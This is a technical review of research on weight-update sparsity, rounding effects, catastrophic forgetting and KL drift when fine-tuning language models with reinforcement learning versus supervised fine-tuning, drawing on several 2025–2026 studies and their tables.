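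However, steps don't always point in the same direction. If they do, 1,000 steps of 0.000001 move a weight by 0.001. If the direction of each step is random, most of the steps cancel, and the weight typically ends only about 0.00003 from where it began. A change that small alters the stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.016. Sparsity after a long run therefore also depends on how consistently training pushes each weight in one direction.

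Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of rounding directly. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights using GRPO and counted how many weights changed from one update to the next in different number formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed per update (%) |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46 |
| 16-bit float with ten bits for digits (FP16) | 2.43 |
| bfloat16 | 0.61 |
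| 8-bit float (FP8) | 0.07 |

Miahi and Belilovsky found the same pattern in five smaller models. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. A lack of gradient therefore cannot explain why most weights don't change under RL. Both studies count changes over single updates, so their percentages are not comparable with those for whole training runs.

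Miahi and Belilovsky also trained on answers written by earlier versions of the model. Even when the model wrote new answers only once every 32 updates, more than 98.5% of stored weights stayed the same at each step. This kind of sparsity therefore does not require perfectly on-policy data.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity itself is superficial, since most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate in RL. But they argue that rounding only reveals a deeper tendency of RL to concentrate its changes in certain parts of the weight matrices. They say rounding alone can't explain the pattern because their training software keeps float32 copies of important quantities, so small steps can accumulate.

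One proposed explanation, the three-gate theory, combines a limit on how far each update moves the policy, the structure of the pretrained weights, and rounding.

The limit comes from RL's tendency to stay close to the current policy at each step. If an update $\Delta$ changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then for small $K$

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta \lesssim K
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
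\|\Delta\| \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}.
$$

Here $F$ is again the Fisher information matrix, this time for the training prompts, and $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity in any direction the update can take.

The structure of the weights then affects where the update goes. A weight matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The directions with the largest singular values are the principal directions, and they contribute most to what the matrix does. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's answers are especially sensitive to changes in these directions, so RL makes most of its changes elsewhere. If $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the singular values of directions $k$ and $k+1$, a change $\Delta W$ to the matrix can rotate the top $k$ directions by at most an angle $\phi$, where

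$$
\sin\phi \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\gamma_k}.
$$

Finally, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the remaining ones look sparse.

The mathematics supports only part of this account. These limits apply to any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate. They also apply to each step separately, so many small steps can add up to a large change. A small update can't rotate the principal directions much, but this doesn't prove that RL tends to avoid them.

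The evidence for that tendency is mainly experimental. Zhu and colleagues found that RL left the principal directions and singular values of several models almost unchanged, while SFT altered them more. This was also true of the pair of 14B models with similar mathematics scores. RL-trained agents that searched the web or used other tools showed similarly small changes to those in models trained on mathematics.

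They also identified principal weights, the entries that are largest when only the strongest directions of a matrix are kept. RL changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were initially small. Five RL runs from the same 1.5B model used different data and algorithms, but the sets of weights they changed still overlapped more than expected by chance.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a Qwen3 4B model without changing the function it computes. They rotated some of the weights in both layers and also reordered attention heads in one. They then compared which weights RL changed in the altered and original models. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high elsewhere. They take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights influences which weights RL changes.

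Rounding could explain much of this evidence too. A smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and runs from the same starting model have the same small weights. The changed weights would therefore overlap even if RL's updates were the same size for every weight. Rotating a layer changes which of its entries are small, so rounding would also make the overlap disappear in rotated layers. The results for singular values and principal directions avoid this problem, but they still depend on how far the weights moved, and therefore on the learning rate and length of training.

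A better test is to restrict which weights can change. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for 500 steps and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

| Weights that could change | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 58.6 |
| Principal weights only (50%) | 55.4 |
| All except the principal weights (50%) | 56.9 |
| All except principal weights that are not small (74%) | 58.4 |
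| A random selection of the same size (74%) | 56.9 |

A random selection of weights scored only 1.5 points lower than the weights the theory predicted would be more useful. RL can evidently learn through many different sets of weights.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different SFT models tended to change along shared principal directions, but different RL models did not. This is compatible with the overlap between runs that Zhu and colleagues report, because two runs can change the same weights in different ways.

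### Can researchers predict which weights matter?

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose the weights before training, without relying on which stored values later changed. For each weight $\theta_i$, they measured how sensitive the model's own answers were to it:

$$
F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\partial_{\theta_i} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x))^2\big].
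$$

They then trained Qwen3 1.7B Base on mathematics with RL, but let only the most sensitive weights change. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Training equally many randomly chosen weights worked much less well.

This is stronger evidence that learning can be concentrated in a few weights, because it doesn't come from counting rounded values. But it shows only that these weights are enough for most of the improvement. In ordinary RL, which can update every weight, many others may also change.

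Zhang and colleagues also show why unfamiliar examples could change more weights. The average gradient $g_i$ for a weight satisfies

$$
|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[a(x,y)^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i},
$$

where $a$ depends on the training method. In RL with a right-or-wrong score, the first factor is at most 0.5. In SFT on a single example answer to which the model gives probability $p$, it is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That equals 1 if the model would give the answer half the time, but about 1,000 if it would give it one time in a million. SFT on unfamiliar answers can therefore produce large gradients even for weights with low sensitivity, which fits the results of Mukherjee and colleagues.

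However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so it doesn't directly predict how many weights change. Adam can turn a small but consistent gradient into a full-sized step. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of optimizer also strongly affects sparsity.

### Weight changes in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation offers a useful comparison because the model trains on its own answers, as in RL, but a teacher gives it feedback on every token. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared it with RL and SFT using an 8B Qwen3 model. RL and distillation started from the same SFT model, while the SFT figures measure the changes from the base model to that SFT model:

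| | SFT | Distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights (%) | 8.1 | 51.6 | 77.2 |
| Rotation of principal directions in one layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Relative shift in singular values | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |
| Changed weights that were among the smallest 30% (%) | 31.9 | 53.6 | 73.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
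| Training steps | About 5,400 | About 300 | About 1,000 |

Distillation falls between SFT and RL on every measure of change. But the SFT run was much longer and had a higher learning rate for most of training. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough limit on how far a weight could move if every update went in the same direction. That limit is about 0.03 for SFT, 0.001 for RL and 0.0003 for distillation. Much of the difference between SFT and the other two could come from these settings.

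Distillation and RL used the same learning rate, but distillation changed about twice as many weights in less than a third as many steps. Training on the model's own answers therefore doesn't by itself determine how many weights change. A likely reason for the difference is that distillation gives feedback on every token, which pushes the weights more consistently than RL's single score for the whole answer, so fewer steps cancel out.

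The figures also imply that RL changed roughly two thirds of the smallest 30% of weights, but only about a tenth of the others. This is what one would expect if rounding hides many of the changes to larger weights.

Shen and colleagues also found that distillation's updates soon settled into a small number of directions. When they restricted all updates after about the first 20% of training to 16 directions in each weight matrix, distillation performed about as well as before, while SFT got worse. Training on outdated answers or on only a quarter of the tokens didn't change the overall pattern, but replacing most of the teacher's feedback with RL rewards did. The training signal therefore seems to matter more here than whether the answers are up to date.

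This is consistent with the finding that updates have nearly full rank. Rank counts every direction in which the weights change, however slightly, so an update can have nearly full rank even when most of the change lies in a few directions.

### Do fewer changed weights mean less changed behavior?

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. For a small update, and if the effects of different weights are independent, the change in the policy is approximately

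$$
\text{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2.
$$

How much an update changes a model's answers depends on how sensitive the answers are to each weight and how far each weight moves. If a single weight has a sensitivity of 100 and moves by 0.1, the KL divergence between the original and updated models is 0.5 nats. If a billion weights each have a sensitivity of 1 and move by 0.000001, it is 0.0005 nats. In a real network, the weights' effects are not independent, so many tiny changes can reinforce one another and have a large effect.

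A sparse update can still change a huge number of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same when it learned to reason at length through RL directly from a base model. The model has 671 billion weights, so the other 14% amounts to about 94 billion. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that even 0.1% of a model's weights can be enough for most of what RL teaches it.

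A dense update does not necessarily change behavior more than a sparse one. When Shenfeld and colleagues switched from bfloat16 to float32, their RL updates went from sparse to dense, but the models performed the same.

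## Is supervised forgetting a matter of learning rate?

Supervised forgetting is largely a matter of learning rate. SFT with smaller update steps can often learn a new task about as well while forgetting far less. The strongest evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues, who eliminated the forgetting in one of the worst published examples by changing only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). But they reran few of the RL comparisons, and on-policy methods kept an advantage on some tasks.

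### Choosing settings for retention

Researchers usually try several settings and keep the run with the highest score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead choose the run with the highest joint score:

$$
U = \text{gain} - \text{drop}
$$

Each run's score is its gain minus its drop, so a run that gains 30 points and loses 2 scores higher (28) than one that gains 32 and loses 10 (22). The drop is an average over nine categories of earlier ability: coding, instruction following, avoiding common misconceptions, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting jailbreaks, and refusing harmful requests. Because weighting gain and drop equally is a choice, they also tried picking the run with the highest gain among those that lose no more than 2 or 3 points.

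They first looked for better SFT settings in earlier studies' experiments. In one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B learned to call software tools, and six benchmarks measured what it kept:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use (%) | Six benchmarks (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SFT, large steps | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
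| SFT, small steps | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |

The run with small steps scored 9.27 points higher on the benchmarks and 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. Anyone choosing by tool-use accuracy alone would have picked the other run, which forgot much more.

They then turned to the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where SFT had done worst when Llama 3.1 8B learned general knowledge. They reran SFT with large steps, SFT with smaller steps, and GRPO. Each cell gives gain and then drop in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement:

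| Model | New task | SFT, large steps | SFT, small steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

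SFT matched GRPO on general knowledge in the 8B model, with no average loss. In the other three cases, smaller steps removed most of the forgetting, but GRPO either learned more or retained more than SFT.

SFT did better with many small steps than with a few large ones, and the benefit did not come simply from training less. In three of the four cases, the better runs used one fifth the learning rate, but their smaller batches gave eight times as many updates. The sum of the learning rates over all updates was therefore 1.6 times as large as in the runs that forgot heavily.

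A lower learning rate also helped when a model learned tasks in sequence. With a learning rate of 0.00005 throughout, SFT on tool use erased much of the chemistry the model had just learned. When Joshi and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage, the model learned both tasks and kept its general abilities.

### Comparison with self-distillation

They mainly compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In this method, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also sees the example answer.

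With $y^*$ for the example answer, $\hat{y}$ for the student's own answer and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big].
$$

The method works only if the model can use an example in its prompt well. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of tool-use problems by itself and 100% as the teacher, with the example in its prompt. The perfect score is not very surprising because the example contains the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for an SFT model. The teacher therefore gives the student a target that solves the task and stays close to the model's existing behavior.

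Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported that a model trained this way learned three tasks in a row without losing the earlier ones, while SFT forgot each task once it started the next. Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison on chemistry, tool use and questions from the US bar exam, choosing settings for both methods by the joint score. They tried 21 combinations for SFT and twice as many for self-distillation, which has an extra setting. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points:

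| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation and SFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation learned more and forgot less. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3. With a limit of 2 points, the gains were 8.6 and 7.3, so the size of the advantage depends on how much forgetting a developer will accept. The pattern was similar in a 14B model, where self-distillation gained 24.6 points on the bar exam with 3.0 points of forgetting, while SFT gained 19.9 with 5.3 points of forgetting.

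Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before its losses became severe. But it still needed tuning, since choosing its bar-exam settings by accuracy alone increased its gain by 0.1 points and its forgetting by 3.1 points. On chemistry, choosing SFT's settings that way increased its gain by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1 points.

### Most of the loss is in free-form answers

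Joshi and colleagues also split the nine categories by answer format. General knowledge, common sense, pronouns and misconceptions use fixed answer options, while the other five require the model to write a response. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on the written tests, depending on the task and method, but by only 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests.

This suggests that fine-tuning often damages a model's ability to produce a suitable answer more than it damages the model's underlying knowledge. It also means that the choice of benchmarks affects how much forgetting a study finds. Four of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are of the more stable kind.

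Even the chemistry SFT run that lost only 1.4 points on average fell from 73.3% to 64.2% on instruction following and from 21.5% to 18.0% on resisting jailbreaks. Its coding score rose from 60.1% to 65.9%, which offset much of these losses in the average. Self-distillation scored lower than SFT on both weakened abilities, at 57.7% and 13.4%. In the bar exam runs, SFT lost about 19 points in mathematics and self-distillation lost only 2, but both lost about 23 points on instruction following.

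### Did the original studies tune SFT badly?

This criticism does not fit *RL's Razor* very well. Shenfeld and colleagues searched SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and compared frontiers that account for retention. Joshi and colleagues searched rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes from 16 to 64. The ranges are nearly the same, and the settings that Joshi and colleagues found best for chemistry, a rate of 0.00003 with batches of 16, were among those Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried.

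A lower learning rate for RL can't explain the gap in *RL's Razor* either. Its RL runs used rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, well within the SFT range. In the robot experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used the same training configuration for both methods and tried SFT rates as low as 0.000001.

The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that SFT forgets fastest as it approaches its highest accuracy on the new task. But Joshi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the self-distillation paper, even when they chose settings for new-task accuracy alone, and they do not know why.

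The criticism applies more strongly to Chen and colleagues, who did not run a comparable search. They tested two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, with two and ten passes through the data. The lower rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes. However, this test used Self-SFT, in which the model trains on its own earlier answers. It also left a large gap between the two rates, and Joshi and colleagues found good settings for the 1B model within that gap, at 0.00002 with much smaller batches.

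It is also unclear which learning rate the original 8B runs used. The paper by Chen and colleagues gives 0.000005, but their released SFT script uses 0.00005. The higher rate is more likely, because training at that rate reproduced their heavy forgetting, while a run at the lower rate lost only 1.6 points on instruction following. If the original runs did use the higher rate, the small models' learning rate was twice that of the large ones, not 20 times.

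The new study by Joshi and colleagues does not retest most of the RL evidence. They reran GRPO only on the two Llama models and only for general knowledge and instruction following. They did not rerun the RL experiments from *RL's Razor*, and their main comparison includes no RL with a scored answer. In the cases they reran, they searched for better SFT settings but used a single GRPO configuration for each, so tuning GRPO for retention might widen the gap again.

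They also left out Countdown, the number game on which GRPO had the clearest advantage, because the released SFT examples contain no reasoning. If the original runs used the same examples, SFT trained the model to answer without working out the solution. That could explain why the model learned so much less from SFT than from GRPO, and perhaps why SFT damaged its ordinary conversation so badly. The Countdown result would then reflect the examples more than SFT in general.

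### Why smaller steps forget less

Other studies have found the same effect of learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three models with three or four billion weights on medical calculations. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the new task and 38.1% on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and coding. At 0.000001, they averaged 2.4 points lower on the new task (53.4%) but 31.1 points higher on the other tests (69.2%).

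The safe learning rate depends on the model, the data, the batch size and the length of training, so developers can't adopt a single value. For example, the rate that did so much damage here, 0.000005, was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried.

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the model's loss changes on new and old text. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new text, and under certain assumptions, the rise in loss on the old text is at most

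$$
k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,
$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the theory allows some forgetting even with tiny steps. It is also only an upper limit and does not say how much a model will actually forget.

In the same analysis, the largest safe step size shrinks as the training examples contain more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In a product-classification task, models that learned to give only the label could be trained safely at a learning rate of 0.000005, while models that also learned to write out their reasoning needed a lower one. A model's own answers contain few low-probability tokens, which may be why on-policy training is less sensitive to the learning rate. If so, the two explanations for SFT's forgetting, the learning rate and the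 source of the answers, partly overlap.

If hard tokens cause much of the damage, giving them less weight should help. Lin and colleagues tried this by multiplying each token's loss by a power of the probability the model gives it. At the higher learning rate, this raised the average score on the other tests from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the score on the new task from 55.8% to 54.2%. The average on the other tests was still well below the 69.2% retained with ordinary SFT at the lower rate.

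Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that unlikely tokens are often the ones a model most needs to learn. Their method gives the most weight to tokens of intermediate probability. On the chemistry task, it had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than ordinary SFT across several learning rates and training lengths. So the learning rate matters a lot, but other factors also affect how much SFT forgets.

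In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter base models on conversations. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the starting model.

They explain this by noting that, along a single update, the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in loss levels off. Suppose, for example, that a step of size $s$ rotates the representations by $s$ and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$. A step of 0.1 then causes 1.05 units of rotation per unit of improvement, and a step of 1 causes 2. Large steps therefore rotate the representations further to reach the same loss.

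The improvement levels off sooner when the loss has higher curvature, a property called sharpness. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes models sharper and so easier to damage. This would help explain an earlier finding that models can forget more in SFT after longer pretraining. But all their runs lost some general ability, even at the lowest learning rates, and the researchers did not test RL.

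### Replaying earlier data

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that lowering the learning rate below a certain point did not improve retention any further. Reaching the same loss just took proportionally more steps, so halving the rate doubles the length of training.

Replay offers a way around this. The developer mixes earlier data into the new training, or adds a penalty when the model's predictions on earlier data change:

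$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}
$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original pretraining data are often unavailable, but a language model can generate similar text. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct with only the marker that begins a document, and it produced medical abstracts, essays and code that resembled pretraining data. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalizing the KL divergence from the starting model on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks.

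Similar text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But training on that text with the ordinary SFT loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the SFT loss made the model learn another new body of text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions from changing.

Replay also allowed high learning rates with little forgetting in small models trained from scratch, but it worked less well when a model had little spare capacity. For example, a model with six million weights that had already seen 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn more Spanish without getting worse at English, even with replay. Larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less.

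The replay results are further evidence that SFT on outside answers need not cause much forgetting. However, the three benchmarks in the Verilog experiment are all multiple-choice, and fine-tuning tends to lower scores least on that kind of test. The generated text also resembled web documents more than conversations, so the experiment does not show whether replay would protect instruction following, refusals or an assistant's manner.

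### A difference in kind or in robustness?

SFT can learn some tasks with almost no measured forgetting, so off-policy data does not always cause large losses. But on-policy methods seem to work well over a wider range of settings. In the four cases that Joshi and colleagues reran, GRPO lost at most 2 points without any tuning for retention, while SFT with large steps lost between 21 and 33 points.

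Nobody has yet compared RL and SFT across a wide range of tasks while tuning both equally carefully. On the bar exam and in the 1B model, tuning did not close the gap with on-policy methods, so the methods may differ in more than robustness. RL can also cause forgetting, as in the image tasks of Luo and colleagues, where it led to 11-point losses.

Robustness matters a great deal in practice because many developers don't tune for retention. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still found an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities after SFT. Tuning need not be extensive. Joshi and colleagues propose a simple search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever the drop exceeds 2 points. With four settings per task instead of 21, the search found the best one for chemistry and tool use, but its joint score on the bar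 exam was 2.7 points below the best.

But such a search requires tests of the abilities the developer wants to keep, so it doesn't directly protect behavior that nobody measures. For that behavior, a method that causes little forgetting at most settings has an advantage over one that needs careful tuning.

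## Do the findings hold for longer reinforcement learning runs?

The findings may not hold for longer runs. Most experiments that compared RL with SFT ran for a few hundred updates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. No theorem guarantees that a model stays close to its starting point over a run that long, and longer runs appear to change more weights. RL can also cause forgetting within a few hundred steps. But researchers who analyzed long runs mostly measured the weights or the skills being trained, so their results give little evidence of how much earlier ability models lose in such runs.

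### Harder tasks need larger changes

On a single prompt, the closest policy that is always correct has a reverse KL of $-\ln p(S)$ nats from the starting model, where $p(S)$ is the starting success rate. The distance therefore depends on how hard the task was to begin with:

| Starting success rate | Distance to the closest policy that is always right (nats) | Distance to the closest policy that is right half of the time (nats) |
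|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 2.76 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 6.21 |

Every tenfold drop in the starting success rate adds 2.3 nats to the distance in the middle column.

Short experiments tend to use tasks that the starting model can already do some of the time, because RL needs correct answers to reinforce. A model with a success rate of one in a million that writes 16 answers to each prompt would need about 62,500 prompts, on average, to produce one correct answer. RL could teach such a skill only by first training on easier tasks that raise the success rate, which takes a long run. However the model is trained, if it ends up always succeeding on a prompt where it started at one in a million, its KL divergence from the starting model on that prompt will be at least 13.8 nats.

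However, a large KL doesn't always mean that the model has learned much. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, a long RL run at NVIDIA. The starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. If a model uses the right tags in one of every 1,000 answers, learning to use them every time produces a KL of at least 6.9 nats, even if its arithmetic stays the same. ProRL's largest gain, 54.8% on logic puzzles, probably came partly from this change of format.

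### Small steps can add up

RL algorithms such as GRPO limit how far each update moves the policy, but not how far the policy moves in total. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance that the weights move. Suppose each of 1,000 updates has a KL of 0.000001 nats. If they all point in the same direction, the weights move 1,000 times as far as in one update, so the total KL is about a million times as large, or about 1 nat. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the total KL is only about 0.001 nats.

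A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model limits how far the best policy can be from that model. If scores range from zero to one and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the limit is $1/\beta$ nats, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in score. The limit is 20 nats at $\beta = 0.05$, but 10,000 nats at ProRL's value of 0.0001, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

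Distances can also add up when a model learns one task after another, even if it finds the closest solution every time. Take a prompt with three possible answers. The first task rewards B and C, and the second rewards A and C, as might happen when users change their minds about what they want:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Closest solution to the first task | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
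| Closest solution to the second task from there | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final model is 4.6 nats from the starting model. If it had learned only the second task, it would have ended 0.67 nats away, with probability 0.98 on A and 0.02 on C. Training on the first task eliminated A, so A was no longer available when the model learned the second. Real RL would make A very rare instead of impossible, but it would have the same difficulty recovering A because it would draw few or no samples of it.

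This can happen even when tasks don't conflict. Suppose a model must meet ten independent requirements in the same answer and initially meets each one half of the time. Each requirement adds 0.69 nats, so the model ends at least 6.9 nats from where it started, the same minimum distance as for one task with an initial success rate of about one in 1,000.

### Do longer runs change more weights?

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using their stricter count of unchanged weights. The two ProRL models trained the longest, and Zhu and colleagues give the length as more than 3,000 steps:

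| Trained model | Training data | Unchanged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 53.8 |
| Archer-Code | Code | 52.5 |
| DeepCoder | Code | 45.5 |
| ProRL | Mixed | 38.4 |
| ProRL v2 | Mixed | 36.3 |

The ProRL models changed more of their weights than the others, but longer training may not be the only reason. The ProRL models trained on five kinds of problems, while each of the other models trained on one. ProRL also used a learning rate of 0.000002, twice the rate used in many RL experiments, so each weight needed about half as many steps before its stored value changed. ProRL v2 also used a different RL algorithm.

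Tracking a single run gives better evidence for an effect of length. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of changed weights in one attention block of a 1.5B model grew from 240 to 720 updates, and again by 1,200. The changes stayed concentrated in the same rows and columns of the weight matrices.

Even so, ProRL left far more weights unchanged than SFT usually does. The SFT stage that produced its starting model had left only 2.8% of weights unchanged. At ProRL's learning rate, 3,000 updates in the same direction would change the stored value of nearly every weight. More than a third of the weights stayed the same, which suggests that many of the updates cancelled out.

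Mukherjee and colleagues found direct evidence of such cancellation in a shorter run. During training with PRIME, 72% of weights never changed, 8% changed and then moved back, and 20% were different at the end. Comparing only the first and last models would therefore miss some of the movement in between.

Although 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same over more than 8,000 steps, this figure doesn't establish whether a longer run would have changed more of them. It comes from the older, looser count. The model is also more than 400 times as large as the ProRL models, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to have sparser updates.

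### Resetting the reference model

ProRL is one of the best-documented long RL runs. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours, roughly a ninth of what DeepSeek used on RL for the far larger R1. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding.

Liu and colleagues had to intervene repeatedly during training. They used a KL penalty to keep the model near a reference model, initially the starting model. As training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and slowed learning. At some points the KL spiked and progress stalled. When they simply extended the first stage of training, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, even though a sixth of the training problems were about coding.

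They solved this with a hard reset, which replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Training stabilized again and scores kept rising. They describe at least three such resets over eight stages.

After a reset, the KL penalty no longer holds the model near the original. The measured KL drops to zero, however far the model has already moved. Suppose a run has four stages, each ending 0.1 nats from its own reference. If all four moved the model in the same direction, it would end about 1.6 nats from the original, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. The measured KL would still never exceed 0.1. Liu and colleagues report KL only from the current reference, so their curves don't show whether RL stays close to the original model over a long run.

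The benchmarks also can't show whether the long run preserved abilities outside the training mix, because all five areas they tested (mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following) were part of training. Good scores on all five show that one long run can improve several skills together, but other abilities could have declined without affecting the scores.

Two other problems in the run suggest how that might happen. In the third stage, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, until Liu and colleagues penalized answers that didn't end properly. They also found that without countermeasures, the model's outputs lost most of their variety early in training, so they sampled answers more randomly, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and kept the KL penalty. Standard GRPO without such measures may therefore narrow a model's behavior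 much more over a long run than ProRL did.

### Do the weights keep moving in one direction?

Whether small updates add up or cancel depends on how consistent their directions are. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in 12 RL settings, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its value over training. The median $R^2$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across settings. Their main results extend to 1,200 steps.

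An $R^2$ of this size is weaker evidence of steady drift than it looks, because a straight line fits the path of a weight taking random steps with no preferred direction with an average $R^2$ of about 0.44. The RL runs are clearly above that level, so their weights do seem to drift. The one SFT run in the comparison had a median of 0.43, close to the random-step average. But its learning rate was 1,000 times higher than in most of the RL runs, so the training method may not explain the difference.

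Wang and colleagues trace the drift to the starting model's own successes. If the model stays close enough to its start, the average GRPO update is approximately

$$
g(\theta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}}\; v_R,
$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the current success rate and $v_R$ is the average direction that makes the starting model's correct answers more likely. Because $v_R$ is fixed, the updates keep pointing the same way. The factor in front changes only their size, from 0.5 at a success rate of 20% to 2 at 80%. Individual updates are noisy because a right-or-wrong score rewards or punishes every token in an answer alike, but the noise averages out over many steps.

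This supports the idea that RL mainly strengthens answers the model could already give. But drift also accumulates fastest when the weights keep moving in the same direction. If they move in a straight line and the model's outputs stay about equally sensitive to weight changes, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the model moves away from that point, and Wang and colleagues say it may break down in very long runs.

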